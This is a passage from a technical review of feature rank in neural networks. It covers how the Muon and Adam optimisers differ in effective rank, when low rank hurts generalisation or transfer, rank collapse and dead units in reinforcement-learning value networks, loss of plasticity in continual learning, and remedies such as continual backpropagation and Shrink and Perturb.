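Depth can raise the rank of $H$, although it cannot raise the exact rank of the input-output Jacobian. The rank of $H$ probably rises because a token's initial vector is the same wherever the token occurs, so common words give $H$ many repeated rows. Attention then mixes in the surrounding words, which makes these rows different. The stack that Haggi-Mani and Rish trained had no attention, so it could not make repeated rows different in this way.

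Lombardo and colleagues did not measure the models before training, so their profile does not show whether training raised or lowered the rank of any layer. It does show that rank does not always fall steadily from layer to layer in trained networks.

### Muon and Adam

Feature rank depends on the optimiser as well as on initial weights, depth and weight decay. The optimiser turns gradients into weight changes, and it can favour some directions over others. Adam rescales each weight's step separately. Muon, a newer optimiser, works on the gradient of a whole weight matrix. It smooths the gradient over recent steps to get a matrix $G$ with singular value decomposition $G=U\Sigma V^\top$, then changes the weights by a multiple of $UV^\top$. This replaces every nonzero singular value of $G$ with 1, so a direction with a weak gradient gets as large a step as one with a strong gradient.

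*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this raises the rank in a simple classification problem. There are $m$ groups, such as dogs, each with $n$ classes, such as breeds. Each class has one input, made of a part of strength $a$ shared with its group and a part of strength $b\ge a$ unique to the class. A linear classifier starts from zero and trains with infinitely small steps.

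Because the problem is symmetric, the matrix of centred class scores has only two distinct singular values at any time. One, $v$, belongs to the $m-1$ directions that separate groups, and the other, $u$, to the $m(n-1)$ directions that separate classes within a group. Everything depends on the ratio $\rho=v/u$. The inputs themselves are unbalanced. Their singular values are $\sqrt{a^2n+b^2}$ along the group directions and $b$ along the others, because the shared parts of $n$ classes add up. The optimisers pass on this imbalance to different degrees:

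- Gradient descent begins with weights proportional to the inputs, and the scores multiply those weights by the inputs again, so the imbalance enters twice and $\rho=1+a^2n/b^2$ at the start.
- Muon makes all the weight directions equally strong, so the imbalance enters once and $\rho=\sqrt{1+a^2n/b^2}$ throughout.
- Adam, without its running averages, moves every weight by the same amount up or down, which gives $\rho=1+an/b$ throughout.

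For ten groups of ten classes with $a=b$, the ratio is 3.3 for Muon and 11 for Adam. Ruan and colleagues compute effective rank from squared singular values, and by that formula the class scores have an effective rank of about 54 with Muon and 14 with Adam, out of a possible 99. They prove that for large $m$ and $n$ of comparable size, Muon's effective rank is higher than Adam's at the same training loss. It is also higher than gradient descent's, except at extremely small losses. The theorem concerns the class scores of a model with no hidden layer, so it supports the claim about hidden features only by analogy.

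Ruan and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and ViT-S, an image transformer with 22 million, tuning the learning rate separately for each optimiser. They averaged the effective rank of the hidden features over the 12 layers.

| Optimiser | GPT-2 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 11.1 | 1.9 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | not tested | 3.4 |
| Muon | 16.0 | 6.9 |

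Muon's features had the higher average rank in both models, although plain gradient descent had a higher rank in layers 7 to 10 of ViT-S. Muon's average of 16 in GPT-2 is still small compared with the 768 features in each layer. Because the formula doesn't subtract the mean, values below 2 for ViT-S suggest that a shared component dominates the features.

Features learned with Muon also did better on new tasks. Ruan and colleagues trained ViT-S and the convolutional network ResNet-18 on ImageNet, froze them, and fitted a linear readout on each of four other image datasets. Muon matched or beat the other optimisers in all eight combinations of network and dataset. Language models trained with Muon also had lower error after further training on three instruction datasets. On average, Muon-trained models performed better on blurred images and misspelled text.

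Muon does not always outperform AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026) compares the two. An AI system ran the study and wrote all but one section of the paper. In a small language model, the stable rank stayed high with Muon but collapsed with AdamW, and Muon reached the lower validation loss. In a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the rank did not collapse with either optimiser, and AdamW performed better.

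Beneventano and colleagues suggest that equal steps in all directions help when a task needs many directions but can be useless or harmful when it needs few. The evidence is limited because they did not measure the rank of the features, and the experiments differ in both data and architecture. ViT-S, also a vision transformer, did better with Muon on ImageNet, so the difference between images and text cannot alone explain the reversal.

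### When low rank does harm

Features that span fewer directions than a task needs cannot fit the data, but features can work very well with a rank well below the layer's width. In *Representations Have Trajectories*, a plain convolutional network reached 90.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a stable rank between 1.05 and 1.19. Its effective rank was at least 10.4, so one strong direction kept the stable rank low even though ten or more weaker ones carried enough information to separate ten classes. All 41 convolutional networks whose effective rank had also collapsed stayed at chance accuracy.

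High rank is not a reliable sign of success either. The same study includes 18 convolutional networks with 32 layers and sine activations, trained by gradient descent, whose gradients had vanished in every layer. Their weights never changed, so their features kept a high rank and the networks learned nothing.

In the regression runs, 41% of networks that stayed at a low but not fully collapsed rank reached a loss below 0.001, compared with 35% of those that kept a high rank throughout. After adjustment for architecture, depth, optimiser, activation and target rank, the low-rank runs instead had lower odds of success, 0.29 times those of the high-rank runs. The adjustment did not include the choice of starting weights, half of which had rank one by design, so neither comparison isolates the effect of rank.

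There is also a theoretical reason why compression can help on new examples of the same task. Li and Xu bound the gap between test and training loss, up to constants and logarithmic factors, by

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{l}(d_l+d_{l-1})\,d_{\text{eff}}(H_{l-1})},$$

where $d_l$ is the width of layer $l$ and $d_{\text{eff}}$ is their smoothed count of directions. Take 50,000 training examples and one weight matrix between two layers of 1,000 units. If the incoming features use all 1,000 directions, the expression is 6.3, which is worthless for a loss that lies between 0 and 1. If they use ten, it is 0.63. For a fixed count of directions, the expression still grows with the square root of the width. In Li and Xu's experiments, however, larger networks often compressed their features so strongly that the bound fell as the networks grew, which would help explain why very large networks can generalise.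 To compute the bound from training data alone, one needs a further assumption about how well the training features represent unseen ones, and Li and Xu leave open when it holds.

Feature rank can be too low even for the original classes. In the model that Garrod and colleagues analyse, the rank-2 polygon reaches a lower training loss than neural collapse because its larger scores make its predictions more confident. But it separates the classes by smaller angles. With ten classes, neighbours are 36 degrees apart, compared with 96 under neural collapse. Garrod and colleagues expect such solutions to overfit more, though they do not test this on real data.

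The harm from losing rank is clearest when the task changes. A network that has fully collapsed on the labels "dog" and "cat" maps every dog to the same point, so no readout can recover the breeds. Roger and colleagues saw a similar loss when their language model learned to forecast time series. As its effective rank on text fell from about 165 to 25, it got worse at predicting text. The features had lost directions that were needed for predicting text but not for forecasting.

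Even for transfer, rank alone is an unreliable guide. In the experiments by Ruan and colleagues, ViT-S had about half the effective rank when trained with Adam as with gradient descent (1.9 against 3.4), yet the features learned with Adam transferred better to the new image collections. Transfer depends on whether the surviving directions are useful for the next task, which a single number computed from the singular values does not measure.

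## Feature rank under changing tasks and in reinforcement learning

A network that has compressed its features for one task often fails to rebuild them for the next, although in principle it could, because gradient descent keeps changing every layer. After training on many tasks in a row, a network can learn a new one worse than a freshly initialised network does, which is called loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, because a network can still perform well on its old tasks and be unable to learn new ones. Training on a fixed task does not reveal the loss, because the task continues to require only the features the network has kept.

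Low-rank features are a bad starting point for a new task because they limit what a linear readout can fit. If 1,000 images are given new labels of 1 or −1 at random, a linear readout on features of rank $k$ can fit, on average, a fraction $k/1{,}000$ of the labels' sum of squares, which is 10% for rank 100 and 1% for rank ten. Real labels are easier to fit than random ones, but fitting whatever the readout misses requires changing the features, and that requires gradients that reach the hidden units.

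### Dead units

A ReLU unit is dead when its weighted sum is negative on every input, so that its output and slope are always zero. Each gradient given earlier for a network with one hidden layer contains the output or the slope as a factor, so the gradients for this unit's weights are zero however large the network's error is. Alongside their cloning theorem, Joudaki and colleagues prove more generally that a unit's incoming weights stay fixed for as long as its slope is zero on all the inputs. A tanh unit comes close to this state when its weighted sums are large. At a weighted sum of 10, its slope is about $8\times10^{-9}$.

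Each dead unit adds a column of zeros to $H$, so a layer of 512 units with 400 dead ones has rank at most 112. A dead unit in a later layer can revive if training changes its input features, but one in the first layer can revive only with new data.

### Value networks lose rank

In reinforcement learning an agent chooses actions and receives rewards. Many methods train a network to estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$, meaning the total future reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The training target is

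$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{old}}(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $Q_{\text{old}}$ is an earlier copy of the same network. With a reward of 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and an old estimate of 10, the target is 10.9. This use of the network's own estimates, called bootstrapping, moves the targets whenever the network changes, even if the game stays the same.

Kumar and colleagues found that the last hidden layer of such networks loses rank after an initial learning period. They measured rank as the number of singular values, taken from the largest down, needed to reach 99% of the sum of them all. In networks trained on a fixed set of recorded Atari play, the rank of a 512-unit layer often ended between 20 and 100, and scores generally fell with it. Four times as much data did not prevent the drop. When the agent collected its own data, more gradient steps per step of play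 made the rank fall earlier and the agent play worse.

Several control experiments suggest that bootstrapping causes the fall in rank. The rank still fell when Kumar and colleagues restarted the network from random weights before each new round of targets, so inherited weights cannot explain the fall in that experiment. It also fell when the network only evaluated a fixed policy. It did not collapse when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with the rewards the agent went on to collect.

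Their theory models the network as a regularised regression that smooths its targets. After $k$ rounds, the matrix that turns rewards into value estimates is the regression's smoothing matrix times $I+S+\dots+S^{k-1}$, where $S$ combines the discount, the transitions between states and the smoothing. Where $S$ has an eigenvalue of 0.9, the corresponding eigenvalue of the sum grows from 1 towards 10, but where $S$ has an eigenvalue of 0.1, it grows only towards 1.11, so the spectrum becomes more uneven with each round. Without smoothing, however, the sum converges to the matrix that gives the true values. Some unevenness is therefore part of the correct solution, and the theorem does not distinguish it from harmful unevenness.

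"Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning" tests whether higher rank helps by adding the penalty $\sigma_{\max}^2-\sigma_{\min}^2$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest singular values of each batch's feature matrix. When training used a fixed dataset, the penalty improved the standard deep Q-network (DQN) on all 16 Atari games, by a median of 74.5%, and a more cautious algorithm on 11 of 16, by a median of 14.1%. When data was collected during training, it improved one algorithm by a median of 20.6% but made DQN 11.5% worse. The penalty also falls when all the features shrink by the same factor, which leaves the rank unchanged, so the gains may not come from rank alone.

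### Does rank predict performance?

Kumar and colleagues reported a strong association between low rank and poor play but did not claim that low rank was the cause. In *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested whether it was, on a much larger scale. They trained networks on recorded data from Atari, bsuite (a collection of small diagnostic problems) and DeepMind Lab (three-dimensional navigation tasks), and measured rank with the same 99% count. Some of their Atari runs covered 12 learning rates between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$, and others covered 128 combinations of activation, data set size, added losses and other settings.

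In a narrow set of runs, with one algorithm, small batches and a few learning rates, feature rank and score rose together. With other models and a wider range of settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some networks with collapsed features played as well as the best in the narrow set, and some with high rank played badly.

Much of the disagreement is due to the activation function. Gulcehre and colleagues found that, across 256 configurations on two games, rank and score correlated strongly in ReLU networks but not in tanh networks. On the game Gravitar, ReLU networks with above-median rank scored 1.15 higher than the others on a normalised scale, while the difference was 0.19 for tanh networks. The paper calls these differences treatment effects, but the researchers sorted trained networks by rank rather than setting the rank themselves. They acknowledge that a hidden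 factor could affect both rank and score.

Dead units are the obvious candidate for the cause of the rank loss. Higher learning rates and smaller batches killed more ReLU units, and the number of dead units correlated closely with the loss of rank. Networks trained to imitate the recorded actions, with no bootstrapping, also lost rank at high learning rates, so bootstrapping is not the only cause. Scores suffered only when the rank was extremely low.

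A single low rank measurement is also ambiguous because rank both falls and rises during training. It fell to single digits within a few updates, without harming play, then rose as the agent learned more complex behaviour. In some long runs it fell again, and the score often fell too. Networks trained with very low learning rates had low rank because they were still in the early phase, while those trained with very high learning rates had low rank because they had already collapsed.

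Gulcehre and colleagues also raised the rank directly. A strong auxiliary loss, which trained the features to match across altered copies of the same image, prevented the collapse but made play worse. They also froze an agent partway through training and let a copy continue learning from the frozen agent's play. Training the copy on actual returns raised its rank. Its score still dropped, but on most games by less than with bootstrapping.

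They then used rank to pick a learning rate without playing the game, and measured the regret, the shortfall from the best choice. Lower regret is better, although the paper's explanation of the scale is reversed.

| Selection rule | Regret after 2 million steps | Regret after 20 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rank | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Fewest dead units | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Rank was the better guide early in training, but dead units were better later, so a user would need to know how far training had progressed. Both sides agree that severe rank collapse goes with poor play in ReLU networks trained for a long time. At higher ranks, the evidence favours Gulcehre and colleagues. In their later benchmark, Yuan and colleagues treat how to measure plasticity as an open question and record dormant units, two kinds of rank, and the sizes of weights and gradients.

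### Thousands of tasks in sequence

Lyle, Rowland and Dabney studied capacity loss in reinforcement learning in 2022. Joudaki and colleagues cite that work for the finding that neither growing weights nor inactive units alone consistently explain loss of plasticity. Supervised learning offers a cleaner test, because the network's behaviour does not affect the data it receives. Dohare and colleagues published extensive supervised experiments in *Nature* in 2024.

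Dohare and colleagues' main benchmark, Continual ImageNet, pairs up 1,000 classes of photographs to make a long sequence of two-class problems. For each pair, a network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers made 250 passes through 1,200 small training images and was then tested on 200 others. They reset the two output units at each change of task but did not reset any other weights. Tasks do not get harder over time, so falling accuracy means the network is learning worse. In the preprint, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network. The published results average 30 runs and show the same pattern at every learning rate tested.

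A second experiment trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, adding five classes at a time until it included all 100. The old images stayed available, so the network did not have to retain old classes without further training on them. Up to 40 classes, it was more accurate than a network retrained from scratch on the same classes. By 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower than the retrained network's, even though it used batch normalisation and weight decay. Many of its units had become almost always inactive, and the 99% count of its last hidden layer had dropped.

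Dohare and colleagues looked for causes in a cheaper problem, a sequence of 800 tasks in which each task scrambles the pixels of 60,000 handwritten digits in a new way. The network had three hidden layers of 2,000 ReLU units and saw each image once. Accuracy first rose from task to task and then fell steadily. Three other changes accompanied the fall:

- up to 25% of the units died;
- the average size of the weights kept growing;
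- the effective rank, measured on 2,000 images before each task, went down.

They suggest that each task leaves a low-rank solution from which the next one starts. They also state that a dead first-layer unit stays dead forever because pixel values are never negative. That holds if the unit's weights and bias are all negative, but a unit with some positive weights could become active again when a new scrambling moves bright pixels onto those weights.

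Changing the activation did not prevent the loss of plasticity. In tests of six activations on a slowly changing regression task, with 100 runs each, the error of ReLU and tanh networks rose to the level of a linear model. Tanh networks avoided rank collapse in the experiments of Gulcehre and colleagues, so avoiding collapse in one setting does not guarantee plasticity in another. However, the regression network had only five hidden units, too few to fit its target even at its best.

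### Dead units, duplicates and rank together

Joudaki and colleagues tracked the symptoms together in a fully connected network with five hidden layers, a small convolutional network, an 18-layer residual network and a vision transformer. They divided the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, into 40 tasks of five classes each and trained for 500 steps per task, with five random seeds. They counted a unit as dead if its output was practically zero on more than 95% of inputs, and two units as duplicates if the cosine between their outputs exceeded 0.95.

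As training accuracy fell, the share of dead or duplicate units rose and the effective rank declined. The mix of these changes varied by architecture. Because they happened together, these runs cannot show which came first. The duplicate count uses pairwise cosines, so it misses linear dependence that involves three or more units.

Joudaki and colleagues argue that duplicate and dead units both follow from the theory of how activation functions change correlations. Neural collapse pulls features into a few directions, which favours duplicates. Dead units can come from the opposite pressure, to make features less correlated. A ReLU reduces the correlations between units more strongly when its bias is more negative. With Gaussian weighted sums of variance 1, the linear weight $w_1$, which measures how much correlation survives, is 0.73 at zero bias and 0.09 at a bias of −2. But at −2 the unit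 is active on only 2.3% of inputs, so very few examples can change its weights. A layer can therefore have a high rank and still learn slowly. The calculation shows that lower correlation goes with rarer activation, but not that ordinary training makes biases more negative.

### Reinforcement learning agents over long runs

Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that the problem had received less attention in on-policy methods, where the agent learns only from its recent behaviour. Dohare and colleagues tested one such method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), on a simulated four-legged robot that must walk forward. With constant friction between feet and floor, performance rose for about 3 million steps, where most published experiments stop, and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. Most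 units had gone dormant and the 99% count had dropped sharply. The agent also lost a way of walking it had once learned, so forgetting contributed too.

Part of the failure comes from the optimiser. Adam's standard settings update its running average of squared gradients 100 times more slowly than its running average of gradients. After a period of near-zero gradients, one sudden gradient $g$ therefore causes a step of about $0.1g/\sqrt{0.001g^2} \approx 3.2$ times the learning rate. If both averages update at a rate of 0.01, the step is only 0.1 times the learning rate. Using equal rates made PPO perform much better but did not stop the decline.

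The same symptoms can also appear when a network learns several tasks at once. Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model for All Tasks*, trained a single transformer on eight Atari games simultaneously. It learned simple games such as Pong steadily, but on harder ones, such as Seaquest, it improved and then collapsed late in training. As it collapsed, the share of dormant units rose sharply, the internal state vectors grew and the effective rank of the features declined. Pu and colleagues attribute this to gradients from the easy games dominating those from the hard ones. Adding the game's identity as an input barely helped. The largest gain came from replacing the feedforward layers with a mixture of experts, a set of parallel sub-networks of which each input uses only a few. That model had fewer dormant units and stable state vectors, but the comparison does not show how much either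 contributed to the gain.

### Continual backpropagation

Remedies are the best available test of whether rank matters, because they change the network deliberately. Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation, which performs ordinary gradient descent but occasionally replaces the least useful hidden unit in each layer. After every gradient step, it does the following:

1. It updates each unit's utility, $u\leftarrow0.99\,u+0.01\,|h|\sum_k|w_k|$, where $h$ is the unit's output and the $w_k$ are its outgoing weights.
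2. It excludes units younger than a set age, such as 1,000 steps, so that new units have time to become useful.
3. It adds a small fraction of the number of remaining units to a counter. When the counter exceeds 1, it selects the unit with the lowest utility.
4. It draws new random incoming weights for that unit, sets its outgoing weights to zero, resets its age and utility, and subtracts 1 from the counter.

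With 512 units and a fraction of $10^{-5}$, the counter grows by 0.00512 per step, so the layer replaces one unit about every 200 steps. Because the new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, adding it does not change the network's output. The gradient for its incoming weights is therefore also zero at first, but the outgoing weights change at the next step and the unit then begins to learn.

The method readily replaces dead units because their utility decays to zero. Clones are harder to detect because utility measures how much a unit contributes, regardless of whether another unit contributes the same thing. Two clones with large outgoing weights therefore both have high utility.

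Joudaki and colleagues nevertheless found that continual backpropagation also reduced duplication. They used a regression task in which the input is a string of bits, some random at each step and others flipping only occasionally, and a fixed random network produces the targets. They trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for the first 2.5 million of 5 million samples, during which the feature rank fell, duplicates appeared and the error rose. After they switched to continual backpropagation, all three trends reversed. Wider networks formed more duplicates under SGD and gained more from the switch. Rank and performance both recovered, but continual backpropagation also removes dead units, so the experiment does not show that higher rank alone restored performance.

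On Continual ImageNet, continual backpropagation outperformed every other method. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, it eliminated the loss of plasticity and finished with 76.13% accuracy on all 100 classes, a high 99% count and almost no dead units. On the 5,000th ImageNet task, it reached its best accuracy after ten passes through the data, whereas a newly initialised network needed about 125. In the robot experiments, it needed a little weight decay to work reliably, and with both, PPO kept improving throughout the run.

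### Normalisation, resets and noise

Batch or layer normalisation helps prevent dead units by keeping each unit's weighted sums near the part of the activation where the slope is not zero. Layer normalisation also makes each unit's input depend on the other units in its layer, so gradients can reach a dead unit through them. In the Tiny ImageNet experiments, it kept the effective rank higher and reduced the number of dead and duplicate units.

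Dohare and colleagues found the opposite in the scrambled-digit problem. Normalisation raised the rank and accuracy at first, but both later fell below those of the plain network. Their version of normalisation updates its statistics one example at a time, and they trained on 48 million examples, whereas Joudaki and colleagues trained on batches for 20,000 steps. Normalisation may therefore only delay the loss of rank. Yuan and colleagues implement a variant that also rescales the weights to their initial size at intervals, because normalised layers learn more slowly as their weights grow.

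Resets can apply to whole layers or selected units. Reinitialising the final layers restores random features there but destroys what they had learned, so the agent needs a large store of past experience to relearn from. Plasticity injection avoids this loss by adding a new random layer and subtracting a frozen copy of it. This leaves the output unchanged while giving gradient descent fresh weights to train. ReDo resets units whose average output falls below a set fraction of the layer's average. In a preliminary comparison on the walking robot, PPO with ReDo and weight decay did much better than plain PPO but worse than PPO with weight decay alone.

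Noise can separate clones and revive dead units. Shrink and Perturb applies it to all the weights:

$$\theta\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,\theta+\beta\,\theta_{\text{new}},$$

where $\theta_{\text{new}}$ is a fresh random initialisation. In a ReLU network without biases, shrinking all the weights by the same factor rescales $H$ and leaves its effective rank unchanged, so any immediate gain in rank must come from the noise. Dropout also supplies noise and separates artificial clones, but it worsened the loss in the scrambled-digit problem and had mixed or harmful effects in the bit-flipping one.

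The scrambled-digit experiments compare most of these methods on the same task.

| Method | Dead units | Effective rank | Loss of plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | rising | falling | clear |
| Weight decay (L2) | rising | lower than Shrink and Perturb | reduced |
| Shrink and Perturb | reduced, still many | lower than plain SGD | almost none |
| Dropout, 10% | like plain SGD | like plain SGD | worse |
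| Normalisation | fewer at first, more later | higher at first, lower later | worse in later tasks |
| Adam | about 60% | sharp early drop | severe |
| Continual backpropagation | almost none | high | none |

Effective rank does not predict which of these methods learn later tasks well. Weight decay and Shrink and Perturb both had lower effective rank than plain SGD and learned later tasks better, while dropout matched plain SGD on rank and learned them worse. Weight size is a better guide, since the three methods that kept weights small were the only ones that helped. This fits the view that large weights make the loss surface harder for gradient descent to follow. But small weights are not enough to ensure good performance. The robot needed such strong weight decay to avoid collapse that it ended up with a poor way of walking.

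Performance has recovered along with rank mainly when the same intervention also removed dead units and controlled the weights, as continual backpropagation does. Results were poorer when rank recovered by other means. The strong auxiliary loss in Atari raised rank but lowered scores, and the small transformers that regained their stable rank after a forced collapse still predicted text worse than networks that had never collapsed.
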